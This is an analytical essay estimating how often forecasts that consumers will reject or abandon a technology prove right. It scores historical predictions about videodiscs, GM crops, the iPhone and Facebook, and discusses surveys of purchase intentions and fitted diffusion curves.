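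In *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services*, Klopfenstein (1989) collected forecasts for videodisc players and VCRs from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and sorted their assumptions into correct and incorrect ones. Carey and Elton's book shows one mistake from that period. In 1980 many people assumed that the disc would beat the cassette because its picture was better, and they gave too little weight to the cassette's ability to record and to the thousands of films already available on it. Forecasters overestimated the videodisc and underestimated its competitor, the VCR.

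Forecasters in the 1990s did no better, according to Stipp (2003) in *The need for better consumer research to improve new technology forecasts*. He found that practically all of their predictions about the future of television and new television technologies were wrong, and he attributed this to identifiable mistakes, not chance. At least one forecast from the period was good. *DIRECTV*, a paper by the team that made the forecast, reports that a 1992 estimate of satellite television subscriptions came close to the actual numbers for 1994 to 1999. The team relied partly on what potential customers said they intended to buy, which Elton had dismissed as worthless evidence in the previous year. However, the team was judging its own work, and it would have had less reason to publish if the forecast had been wrong.

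Stipp's finding doesn't give a base rate for rejection forecasts, because a wrong forecast can be too high or too low. Most of the wrong forecasts Carey and Elton describe were too high. Wall Street analysts expected 30 million satellite telephone users by 2006, and there were about half a million. A consulting group expected at least half of American households to have a "screen phone", a telephone for getting information online, by 2005, and none did. Anyone who contradicted these forecasts would have been right. But Carey and Elton use them to illustrate error, so they are as biased a sample as Digital Trends' list of bad predictions, in the opposite direction.

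The book's clearest example of a pessimistic forecast was also wrong. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T that the world would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but the United States alone had 106 million by then. AT&T left the market and later paid about $16 billion to get back in.

| Forecast | Date | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000 (McKinsey) | Early 1980s | Wrong | Wrong |
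| RCA's videodisc player is no "mainstream breakthrough" (Mitchell) | January 1981 | Right | Right |
| RCA will sell 200,000 players in 1981 (RCA) | February 1981 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 million American households with videotex in 1990 (median of six) | Early and mid-1980s | Wrong | Wrong |
| Videotex "may never arrive" (analysts in the Los Angeles Times) | 1986 | No verdict | Wrong |
| CD-i will never succeed except in niches (Taylor) | November 1986 | Right | Right |

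Whether the analysts of 1986 were right depends on what videotex means. The newspaper described it as a computer service providing news, advertising, banking and shopping at home, which fairly describes much of the Web. In 1996, the online service AOL alone had 5 million American subscribers, about 5 percent of households. If videotex means only the kind of service that Gateway ran, it never arrived.

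### Products that failed and ideas that came back

Elton distinguished between a product and its class. A class fails only if every product in it fails, so forecasting the failure of one videotex service is much safer than forecasting the failure of online services in general. He also suspected that many failed ideas would merely "take much longer than expected to succeed in some modified form".

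The videophone is the best example of a technology that consumers rejected. In the 1960s AT&T forecast that one million of its Picturephones would be in use by 1980, but hardly anyone bought one. Several rounds of new models also failed. In *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, Wymbs and Schnaars (2004) treated the videophone as an extreme case of a new technology that did not take off. In 2010 Carey and Elton were not willing to predict that any of the new uses they could think of would succeed. They reasoned, sensibly, that a buyer had few people to call and that a caller on an ordinary telephone can walk around or do something else.

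Smartphones and laptops with cameras then solved the problem of having nobody to call, because people already owned them for other reasons. Video calls are now routine. A 1970 forecast that consumers would reject picture telephones would be right on the lenient score, which has a ten-year limit, and wrong on the strict score.

In 1983 the research firm Link Resources forecast that 1.8 million American households would subscribe to satellite television by 1985. There were no subscribers that year, because the service had proved too expensive to launch. Households had no chance to accept or reject it until companies offered it in the 1990s, when millions subscribed.

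### Failures and successes compared

The table compares three failed technologies with four that survived forecasts of rejection. It describes each one around the time of the forecasts. A few entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Adoption so far | Repeat use | Closest substitute | Price | Visible to others | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone, 1960s and 1970s | Almost none | Too few users to tell | Telephone | High | Only to the other caller | Both callers |
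| RCA videodisc, 1981 | Almost none | High | VCR | Falling | Hardly | Household |
| Videotex, 1983 to 1986 | Under 1 percent | Low | Newspapers, catalogs, cash machines | Terminals falling, Gateway's fees rising | Hardly | Household |
| Microwave oven, mid-1970s | About 4 percent of homes | Unclear | Stove | Falling | Hardly | Household |
| GM crops, 1999 | About half of US soybeans | High | Conventional seed | Above ordinary seed | No | Farmer |
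| iPhone, 2007 | None | Not yet known | Other phones | Soon cut | Yes | Buyer |
| Facebook, 2014 | 1.23 billion users | 62 percent daily | Other networks | Free | Yes | User |

High adoption is the most reassuring sign, since both technologies that already had it survived. Low adoption is much less informative, because the microwave and the iPhone started from almost nothing and succeeded, while the videodisc started the same way and failed.

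Low repeat use is a stronger warning, and the company running a service can see it early. Gateway's managers knew that most of their subscribers were leaving each month, while outsiders knew only the total number of subscribers. High repeat use is a good sign only if the users are typical consumers, and videodisc buyers were not typical.

Price is a limited guide to demand, because a falling price can mean either that a manufacturer has learned to make a product more cheaply or that the product isn't selling. The cheapest RCA videodisc player cost $149 by October 1984, 70 percent less than the original, but by then RCA was clearing its stock. Even a free product may not be used much. France gave households free terminals for Minitel, its videotex service, and had distributed 5 million by early 1990, but average use was still under three minutes a day.

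Every product in the table had a substitute, so it is useful to compare what the two could do. A VCR did the videodisc player's job and also recorded, for slightly more money. The Picturephone could reach almost nobody, unlike the telephone, which reached nearly everyone. The microwave, by contrast, did not have to beat the stove, because people could own both. Whether a product is better than its substitute seems the most informative of the features, but it is also the easiest to judge in hindsight. In 2007, for example, Steve Ballmer thought that phones with keyboards were better for business customers.

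Visibility does not distinguish the technologies consumers rejected from those they accepted. It may have helped smartphones spread, but it can also hurt a product. Google stopped selling Glass, its $1,500 spectacles with a built-in camera, to the public in January 2015, after many people had objected that wearers could film them without their knowledge. Who decides whether to adopt a technology doesn't distinguish the two groups in these seven cases either, though it matters in others. The GM potato, for example, failed because a few large food companies refused it.

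Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Suppose that someone assigned a feature to the seven technologies by tossing a coin for each. Of the 128 possible results, 2 would separate the failures perfectly from the successes, because either group could be the one with the feature. With six features, the chance that at least one does so by luck is:

1 − (126 ÷ 128)⁶ = 0.09

The calculated risk of finding a spurious pattern is 9 percent, but the true risk is higher because knowing the outcome can influence how someone fills in the doubtful cells.

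The evidence that widely used technologies survive forecasts of abandonment is also weak. GM crops and Facebook survived them, and microwave ovens and smartphones did so again in the 2010s, when most American households already had them. But if each technology had only a 50% chance of surviving, all four would still survive one time in sixteen.

### Widely used technologies that people gave up

A counterexample would have to be a technology that a large share of people used and then dropped because they disliked it, without moving to something better. Most abandoned technologies don't qualify. People gave up VCRs for DVDs and streaming, Minitel for the internet, and MySpace for other social networks.

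Citizens' band (CB) radio, which lets people talk to strangers nearby over shared channels, is a partial example. It was an American craze in the mid-1970s, but sales collapsed within a few years, long before most people could buy a mobile phone. Most households had never owned a CB radio, though, and its users seem to have grown bored or tired of crowded channels, although truck drivers kept using it.

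Aerosol sprays are a better candidate because people had a clear objection to them. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and many Americans switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants before the government banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978. But they rejected only the propellant, and spray cans with other gases are still on sale.

The cigarette is the strongest candidate for a technology that consumers rejected, if a mass-produced drug counts as a technology. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and health, and only about one in ten do now. Most of the decline came before electronic cigarettes were widely available, so a better product doesn't explain it. Taxes and indoor smoking bans helped, so the decline was partly due to institutions, but millions of people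 also quit because they feared for their health. More than a third of American adults still smoked ten years after the report, so a forecast that smoking would disappear within a decade would have been wrong.

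## Calculating the base rate

The case histories contain 33 rejection forecasts with a verdict on at least one of the two scores, including the two remote-shopping forecasts used to explain the scoring. In the "Kind" column, "refusal" is a forecast that people will not buy something new. "Leaving" is a forecast that current users will give up a technology or that its growth has ended. "Block" is a forecast that food companies, utilities, courts or governments will stop a technology.

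| Year | Claim | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Skeptics in Time: remote shopping will flop | Refusal | Wrong | Right |
| 1978 | "Some observers": lawsuits will swamp microwave makers | Block | No verdict | Wrong |
| Early 1980s | McKinsey: 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000 | Refusal | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1981 | Mitchell: RCA's videodisc player is no breakthrough | Refusal | Right | Right |
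| 1984 | Office of Technology Assessment: no more US nuclear expansion this century | Block | Right | Right |
| 1986 | Los Angeles Times analysts: videotex may never arrive | Refusal | No verdict | Wrong |
| 1986 | Taylor: CD-i will succeed only in niches | Refusal | Right | Right |
| About 1992 | Flavin: the end of the nuclear age | Block | Wrong | Right |
| 1995 | Stoll: people won't shop online | Refusal | Wrong | Wrong |
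| 1998 | WISE: nuclear capacity has passed its turning point | Block | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1999 | Flavin and Lenssen: sustained nuclear decline by 2002 | Block | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1999 | Department of Energy: nuclear capacity will halve | Block | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1999 | Ramey: GM crops are "dead" | Leaving | Wrong | Right |
| 1999 | Ramey: they will become a "pariah" | Leaving | No verdict | Right |
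| 1999 | Ramey: they will be a liability to farmers | Leaving | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1999 | Ramey: virtually all food companies will drop them | Block | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1999 | Ramey: 140 million acres in 2001 is at risk | Leaving | Right | Right |
| 1999 | Mitsch and Mitchell: non-GM crops will earn a premium | Refusal | Right | Right |
| 1999 | Kilman: GM seed sales will fall in 2000 | Leaving | Wrong | Wrong |
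| 2007 | Sprague: Apple won't sell nearly 10 million iPhones in 2008 | Refusal | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2007 | Lynn: the iPhone won't make a long-term mark | Refusal | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2007 | Ballmer: no significant market share for the iPhone | Refusal | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2007 | Mawston: Apple will be a niche player for years | Refusal | No verdict | Right |
| 2011 | Schneider: Fukushima begins nuclear power's final chapter | Block | No verdict | Right |
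| 2012 | Morton: nuclear power may never be more than marginal | Block | No verdict | Right |
| 2013 | Press reports: Facebook is losing its younger users | Leaving | Right | Right |
| 2014 | Cannarella and Spechler: Facebook at a fifth of its peak by December | Leaving | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2014 | Newspapers: Facebook will lose 80 percent of users by 2017 | Leaving | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2014 | Quartz: the slow death of the microwave | Leaving | Wrong | No verdict |
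| 2015 | Ericsson's respondents: no smartphones in five years | Leaving | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2018 | Smartphone shipments have peaked | Leaving | Right | Right |
| 2018 | Smartphone use has peaked | Leaving | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2023 | Gartner: half of consumers will abandon or limit social media | Leaving | No verdict | Wrong |

The table omits forecasts of growth and forecasts with no verdict on either score, such as eMarketer's on Twitter. The hits are as follows.

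| Kind | Right, strict score | Right, lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 of 9 | 5 of 11 |
| Leaving | 3 of 11 | 5 of 12 |
| Block | 1 of 6 | 4 of 9 |
| All | 7 of 26 | 14 of 32 |

All seven nuclear forecasts count as block forecasts because households don't order reactors, but WISE worded its forecast as a peak claim, and others could be read that way too. If all seven counted as leaving forecasts instead, the leaving group would have 4 hits in 16 on the strict score, and only one block forecast would have a strict verdict.

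### What a small sample can show

Seven hits in 26 is 27 percent, but another collector with 26 other forecasts could easily get 15 or 40. One standard way to allow for this starts from a uniform prior, which treats every base rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before anyone looks at the data. After k hits in n forecasts, the best estimate is then:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the count, so two hits in 12 give 3 ÷ 14, or 21 percent, instead of the raw 17 percent. The correction matters most when there are no hits, since a raw count of 0 in 4 would imply that the event can never happen, while the formula gives 17 percent.

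The method also gives a 95 percent interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true base rate if the prior is reasonable and the forecasts are independent. For 2 hits in 12 forecasts, the interval runs from 5 to 45 percent. For 20 hits in 120, it would narrow to roughly 11 to 24 percent.

On the strict score, the table's 7 hits in 26 give an estimate of 29 percent, with an interval of 14 to 46 percent. On the lenient score, 14 hits in 32 give 44 percent, with an interval of 28 to 61 percent. The strict estimates by kind of claim are 36 percent for refusal (interval 12 to 65), 31 percent for leaving (10 to 57) and 25 percent for blocks (4 to 58). These intervals overlap so much that the counts don't justify trusting one kind of claim more than another.

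### Doubtful cases and repeated ones

Eight entries arguably don't belong in the table. Ramey's remark about 140 million acres forecast slower growth, and Mitsch and Mitchell's forecast was about a price. A rejection forecast has to be public, but Taylor's was private and McKinsey gave its advice to a client. The two claims from 2018 are different readings of the phrase "peak smartphone", and no specific person made either. The reports about young Facebook users described a loss that had already begun. The newspapers' forecast for 2017 loosely copied Cannarella and Spechler's.

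Excluding these eight leaves 18 forecasts, of which only 2 are right on the strict score, Mitchell's on the videodisc and the Office of Technology Assessment's on American reactors. The estimate falls to 15 percent. This lower figure is also somewhat suspect, because five of the eight excluded forecasts were right, and anyone who chooses which cases to drop already knows how they turned out.

Forecasts about the same technology also tend to be right or wrong together. Ballmer, Lynn and Sprague all predicted that the iPhone would fail, and all three were wrong. One remedy is to count each technology once, as a hit if most of its forecasts were right. The 26 forecasts cover nine technologies: online shopping, GM crops, microwave ovens, nuclear power, Facebook, smartphones, ordinary mobile phones, the videodisc and CD-i. Only the videodisc and CD-i count as hits.

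| Forecasts counted | Right | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, strict score | 7 of 26 | 29 percent | 14 to 46 |
| All, lenient score | 14 of 32 | 44 percent | 28 to 61 |
| Without the eight doubtful ones, strict | 2 of 18 | 15 percent | 3 to 33 |
| Without the eight doubtful ones, lenient | 9 of 24 | 38 percent | 21 to 57 |
| One verdict per technology, strict | 2 of 9 | 27 percent | 7 to 56 |
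| Both adjustments, strict | 1 of 7 | 22 percent | 3 to 53 |

The strict estimates range from 15 to 29 percent. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the forecasts were a random sample, but most of the forecasts are famous ones.

The hits also rarely involve people giving up something they already used. The exception is American teenagers leaving Facebook, many of them for Instagram. The other strict hits concern two products that never caught on, a halt to building reactors, a missed acreage forecast, a price premium and yearly phone shipments.

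### How far one forecast should move an estimate

Someone estimating whether people will abandon a widely used technology can start with how often that happens, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a rejection forecast should change the estimate. Nobody has measured the three inputs this requires, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Imagine 100 widely used technologies, of which people later abandon 10. Suppose commentators predict rejection for 80 percent of those 10 and for 50 percent of the 90 that last. That makes 8 correct forecasts and 45 wrong ones:

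8 ÷ (8 + 45) = 0.15

A forecast of rejection raises the estimated chance that a technology will be abandoned from 10 percent to 15 percent. The increase is small because commentators predict rejection almost as often for technologies that last as for those that are abandoned.

The next table varies the inputs. Each cell gives the chance of abandonment after a forecast.

| Technologies that draw a rejection forecast | 5 percent abandoned | 10 percent abandoned | 20 percent abandoned |
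|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of abandoned, 20 percent of lasting | 17 percent | 31 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 percent of abandoned, 50 percent of lasting | 8 percent | 15 percent | 29 percent |
| 90 percent of abandoned, 80 percent of lasting | 6 percent | 11 percent | 22 percent |
| 60 percent of abandoned, 80 percent of lasting | 4 percent | 8 percent | 16 percent |

In the bottom row, a rejection forecast slightly raises the probability that the technology will become widely used. That could happen if technologies that last have more years to attract such forecasts. In the top row, commentators seldom predict the rejection of technologies that become widely used, so their forecasts deserve serious weight. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a researcher would need a list of widely used technologies that includes those for which nobody predicted rejection, and no such list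 seems to exist.

The starting figure is nearly as uncertain. Forecasts that people would abandon GM crops, microwave ovens, Facebook and smartphones all proved wrong. Zero correct forecasts out of four gives an estimate of 17 percent, with an interval from under 1 to 52 percent. Because all four technologies had already drawn such forecasts, their record is comparable to the figures in the table's cells, and it is compatible with nearly all of them.

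Several forecasts are stronger evidence than one only if the forecasters reached their conclusions independently. Two independent forecasts like the one in the worked example would raise a 10 percent probability of rejection to 22 percent. Newspaper reports that repeat a single study, as they did with Cannarella and Spechler's, add no further evidence.

### Published track records

Other researchers have scored much larger collections, though nearly all of these consist of predictions that something new would happen. The best known is a list of 100 technical innovations "very likely" by 2000, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published in 1967. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) counts fewer than half of them as good and timely. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains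 that eight experts rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and an item passed if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 percent passed. The panel gave its best marks to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of its worst to human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. To check whether they meant something weaker, Muehlhauser looks at their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, a probability of 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more likely than that. By this reading they were badly overconfident.

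Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to a wider set of sources. A forecast succeeded if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 succeeded, or 37 percent. Forecasts based on measured trends did best, at 48 percent across all subjects, and those based on expert opinion did worse, at 16 percent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study, however, so the gap may reflect that study's faults.

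The lowest scores come from reviews of bold predictions. The marketing professor Steven Schnaars published *Megamistakes*, a book on failed technology forecasts, in 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reports that he found only about 20 percent of technology forecasts accurate. Luu scored well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions* and found that 3 percent of Michio Kaku's predictions were accurate, 7 percent of Ray Kurzweil's and 10 percent of Patrick Dixon's. Others had credited Kurzweil with 86 percent, and one of them cited the same list of predictions that Luu scored at 7 percent. The choice of scorer can evidently matter more than whether the scoring rule is strict or lenient.

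Two studies report much better results. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80 percent of the magazine's outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction, but they looked only a year ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, judged 1990s forecasts of weapons in 2020 to be quite accurate. Armed forces plan and pay for those technologies themselves, so consumers could not reject them.

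None of these percentages is a base rate for rejection forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's list includes many things that nobody managed to build, and a critic who predicted that every item would fail to appear would have been right about 55 percent of the time without knowing anything about consumers. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that such records rarely include a simple forecasting method for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 45 percent is good or bad for predictions of that difficulty.

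### Too much adoption or too little

When forecasters miss, they usually expect too much. Of the seven scored forecasts of growth or acceptance in the case histories, only Litton's, on microwave ovens, was right on the strict score. The other six expected too much or expected it too soon, as did six of the seven projections of nuclear capacity. Schnaars called most growth-market forecasts "grossly optimistic", in a passage quoted in *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, found the same pattern in the Hudson Institute's predictions. He attributed one miss to taste, writing that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, "but we don't want them".

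Mullins concluded instead that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found the same for technology alone. But Mullins measured the error as the gap between the forecast date and the date the event happened, which excludes forecasts of events that never happened, the most over-optimistic ones. Both findings are therefore compatible with Schnaars's, because early and late forecasts may be equally common for things that do arrive, while many others never arrive.

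Computing is the main exception. Albright found forecasts about computers and communication about 80 percent correct, far better than the rest of the list, and Schnaars called computers the only industry in which dazzling predictions consistently came true. *Predicting the market evolution of computers* (Schnaars and Carvalho, 2004) reports that forecasters underestimated computers only before 1950. After that, both expectations and sales soared. According to a column in Display Daily, early forecasts for tablets and e-book readers were all too low, but nobody then foresaw how quickly the e-book reader market would shrink.

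Forecasters' general bias towards optimism does less to prove skeptics right than it might seem. If a promoter expects 60 percent of households to buy a product and 25 percent do, both the promoter and a skeptic who said nobody would want it were wrong. Videotex, for example, fell far short of its forecasts, but it did arrive, so the analysts who doubted it ever would also fail the lenient test. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, tested this directly on American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, but predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change.

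Many over-optimistic forecasts were just early. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces Schnaars's account of the fax machine. In 1968, when businesses were using 4,000 fax machines, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. But the machines were slow and expensive, and annual sales did not approach 300,000 until 1987. Someone who had predicted in 1968 that the fax would flop would have looked right for most of two decades.

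Skeptics are safer forecasting that adoption will fall short of a particular number by a particular date. Ramey's warning about the 140 million acres did this, and it was the only one of his five forecasts to pass the strict test.

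## Checking the evidence behind a new forecast

The base rate gives the starting probability that a rejection forecast is right. How far to move from it depends on the forecaster's evidence, which is usually a survey, a curve fitted to past adoption, or a wave of protest and bad press.

### What people say they will buy

In 1988 Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw pooled 87 studies comparing people's stated intentions with their later behavior. The average correlation was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so intentions accounted for a little over a quarter of the differences in what people did. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews 60 years of research and concludes that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. Plans can change when people lose jobs, cars break down, or products arrive late or turn out worse than expected.

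*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997; final results published in 2007) found that people's stated intentions predict sales better for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for things people buy every week, and over short periods than over long ones. Intentions also predict sales better when people are asked about a particular brand or model rather than a whole category. A poll on whether people will ever accept a new technology is weak in three of these ways, because it covers a new product, a whole category and an unlimited period.

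For products already on sale, forecasts based on consumers' purchase intentions can be more accurate than extending the past sales trend. In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz (2000) found that combining several intentions-based forecasts cut the error by about a third.

A survey can also mislead because most buyers never planned to buy. Thomas Juster, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, followed about 20,000 American households in 1958, and reported in Juster (1964), *Introduction and Summary*, that people who planned to buy always did so more often than people who did not. This held for all 13 products, from cars to garbage disposal units. Yet intentions explained only about a third of the variation in purchases over time. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, gives the reason with a simple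 sum:

share who buy = (share planning to buy × their purchase rate) + (share not planning to × their purchase rate)

Suppose 10 percent of households plan to buy a product. Half of them buy it, and so do 10 percent of the other households, so 14 percent of all households buy it (5 percent who planned to and 9 percent who didn't). The next year, only 8 percent plan to buy it and half of them do, but a price cut persuades 14 percent of the others to buy. Purchases rise to about 17 percent (4 + 12.9), though a forecaster who had only the intentions would have predicted a fall.

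Juster proposed asking consumers for the probability that they would buy. In July 1964 interviewers asked about 800 households to rate their chance of buying a new car within six months, on a scale from 0 ("no chance, almost no chance") to 10 ("certain, practically certain"). Juster (1966) reports in *Empirical Evidence* that the answers averaged 12 percent, but 17 percent of the households bought one, even though strikes that autumn left dealers short of cars. A pilot survey in a Detroit suburb also underestimated purchases, with 17 percent expected and 22 percent actual. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002) also recommends asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no.

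Households in the 1960s were already familiar with cars, but with unfamiliar products the error is often in the opposite direction, as it was with home banking in the 1980s. *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility* (2007) reviews several biases that can lead consumers to overvalue new technology and buy too much of it. So there is no standard correction for a survey in which consumers say they will reject a product. The most useful evidence is what people did after giving similar answers about a similar product, or what they do with their own money. In the French experiment, for example, most opponents of GM food would still buy it at some price.

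### Americans and the COVID-19 vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines provided an unusually large test of whether people refuse a new technology when they say they will. In 2020 Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would get a vaccine if one were available that day. The share who said they definitely or probably would fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, then rose to 60 percent in November. In August 2021, 73 percent told Pew they had received at least one dose.

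A forecast from the September 2020 poll that half the country would refuse would have been wrong by more than 20 points within a year. Most of the rise came before the federal government announced its broad vaccination requirements for workers in September 2021, although some employers and universities already had their own. At the time of the poll, no vaccine had been approved and nobody knew how well one would work. A year later the vaccines were free, the trial results were public, and most people knew someone who had taken one.

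KFF, a health research organization, interviewed adults in January 2021 and again in June. By June, 92 percent of those who had wanted a vaccine as soon as possible had received a dose, compared with 54 percent of those who had planned to "wait and see" and 24 percent of those who had said they would definitely refuse or would agree only if required. Vaccination rates followed the order of people's stated intentions, but a forecast that counted everyone not yet willing as a refuser would have overestimated refusal.

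Pew's November poll did separate the 39 percent of adults who did not plan to get a vaccine into two groups. About half thought they might change their minds, and the rest, 21 percent of all adults, were fairly certain they would not. That 21 percent is close to the 23 percent whom KFF found still unvaccinated in early 2022. The match is partly luck, since some firm refusers later got vaccinated and some willing people never did. Official counts show more adults vaccinated, with 92 percent having had at least one dose by May 2023, but those counts are too high because clinics sometimes recorded later doses as first ones.

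Surveys understated uptake of the COVID vaccine in 2020 but overstated uptake of a similar vaccine in 2023. In September 2023, 47 percent of adults told KFF that they would definitely or probably get that season's updated vaccine, but fewer than a quarter had done so by the following spring. By then people feared the disease less, and the dose was rarely mandatory.

### People who have just tried a product

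Forecasters often quote people who tried a technology and gave up on it, but these people are poor judges of how well they would do with practice. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*.

In one experiment, 48 people traced stars while seeing their hand and the paper only in a mirror. They had four five-minute rounds, and the experimenters paid them for both accurate predictions and finished stars.

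| When people predicted | Stars expected in round 1 | Stars expected in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the instructions | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| After a two-minute try | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Actual result | 5.8 | 17.3 |

Before they tried the task, people were too optimistic about the first round. Two minutes of practice corrected this but made them far too pessimistic about the last round, in which they finished more than twice as many stars as they had predicted. In another experiment, the researchers told people about this error and let them revise their predictions for round 4. The predictions rose only from 9.4 stars to 9.5, while people actually finished 24.2.

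The same thing happened with folding T-shirts and typing on an unfamiliar keyboard. In the keyboard experiment, 33 students said how much the keyboard was worth to them, under rules that rewarded an honest answer. The average value fell from $8.30 before they tried it to $6.58 afterwards.

All of these were physical skills, so the result may not carry over to software. The forecast of rejection could also still be right, because people who think they will never master a product may return it before finding out whether they can. Billeter and colleagues cite a dissertation that found that consumers tried new electronic devices for only 20 minutes on average before giving up, and that half of the products they returned as defective worked perfectly. A forecaster can check by questioning the same users again after a month, including those who have stopped. If the complaints come mainly from people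 in their first week, the forecaster should expect them to lessen among those who keep using the product.

### Fitted curves

Forecasters who have several years of adoption data often fit an S-shaped curve to them and read off the ceiling. The simplest is the logistic curve:

N(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − h)))

N(t) is the share of households that own the product in year t, and M is the ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is, and h is the year in which ownership reaches half the ceiling. Fitting the curve means choosing the M, k and h that bring it closest to the data.

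The marketing professor Frank Bass published a more flexible version in 1969. It gives the number of new adopters in a year:

new adopters = (p + q × N ÷ M) × (M − N)

N is again the share who have already adopted and M is the ceiling, so M − N is the share who will adopt later. The coefficient p is the chance that one of them adopts independently of other people, perhaps because of an advertisement. The coefficient q measures the strength of imitation, which has more effect as more people own the product. If M is 80, N is 20, p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, then (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.25) × 60 gives 7.8 new adopters per 100 households. If p is zero, the Bass curve becomes the logistic curve.

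Both equations need a value for M, and early data hardly constrain it. Here are two logistic curves for an invented product. Curve A has a ceiling of 30 percent, k = 0.7 and h = 6, and Curve B has a ceiling of 80 percent, k = 0.6 and h = 8.25.

| Year | Curve A, percent | Curve B, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
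| 7 | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| 8 | 24.1 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 59.3 |
| 15 | 29.9 | 78.6 |

The curves stay within 0.15 percentage points of each other for the first five years. A random survey of 1,000 households could not distinguish them, because its margin of error is nearly 2 points when ownership is 10 percent. It probably could not distinguish them in year 6 either. By year 7 the gap is more than 5 points, which a survey can detect, but a forecaster who chose curve A in year 5 would already have announced that growth was about to slow.

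In the Bass equation, stronger imitation (a higher q) can offset a lower ceiling, so a fitting program can pair a low ceiling with a high q and still fit the data well. With a ceiling of 80, the 7.8 new adopters in the example needed a q of 0.4. With a ceiling of 30, only 10 households per 100 would be left to adopt, and a q of about 1.1 would give the same 7.8.

The programs tend to estimate a ceiling that is too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data. They refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations as later years became available. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and the estimate of q fell by about 10 percent. They also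 fitted the model to simulated data with a known ceiling. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the model could underestimate that ceiling by 20 percent, even though the data came from the same equation they were fitting.

A 20 percent underestimate would turn a true ceiling of 60 percent into 48, so someone who fits a curve to a growing technology will often wrongly conclude that it has nearly finished growing. Adding 20 percent to every estimate would not reliably correct this. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the adoption curve leans towards early or late buyers.

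*Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias, 2012) makes the same point with a simulation instead of curve fitting. Each simulated person adopts once the combined influence of advertising and earlier adopters exceeds their resistance. If advertising alone wins over a share A, and J measures the strength of social influence, the final share is A ÷ (1 − J). With A at 1 percent, final adoption is 10 percent when J is 0.90 and 50 percent when J is 0.98. After two rounds, however, adoption is 1.90 percent in the first case and 1.98 percent in the second.

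Anyone can test a published curve by leaving out the last two or three years of data, fitting the curve again, and checking whether the new fit predicts those years. Another test is to fix the ceiling at twice the published figure and refit. If the fit is almost as good, the data are not enough to determine the ceiling. It also helps to check which outcomes the equations allow. The epidemic model of Facebook, for example, could only end with every user leaving.

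### Protest and press coverage

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with a 1941 study by the pediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded that more than half of the children she studied were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. By the 1940 census, more than four in five American homes had a radio.

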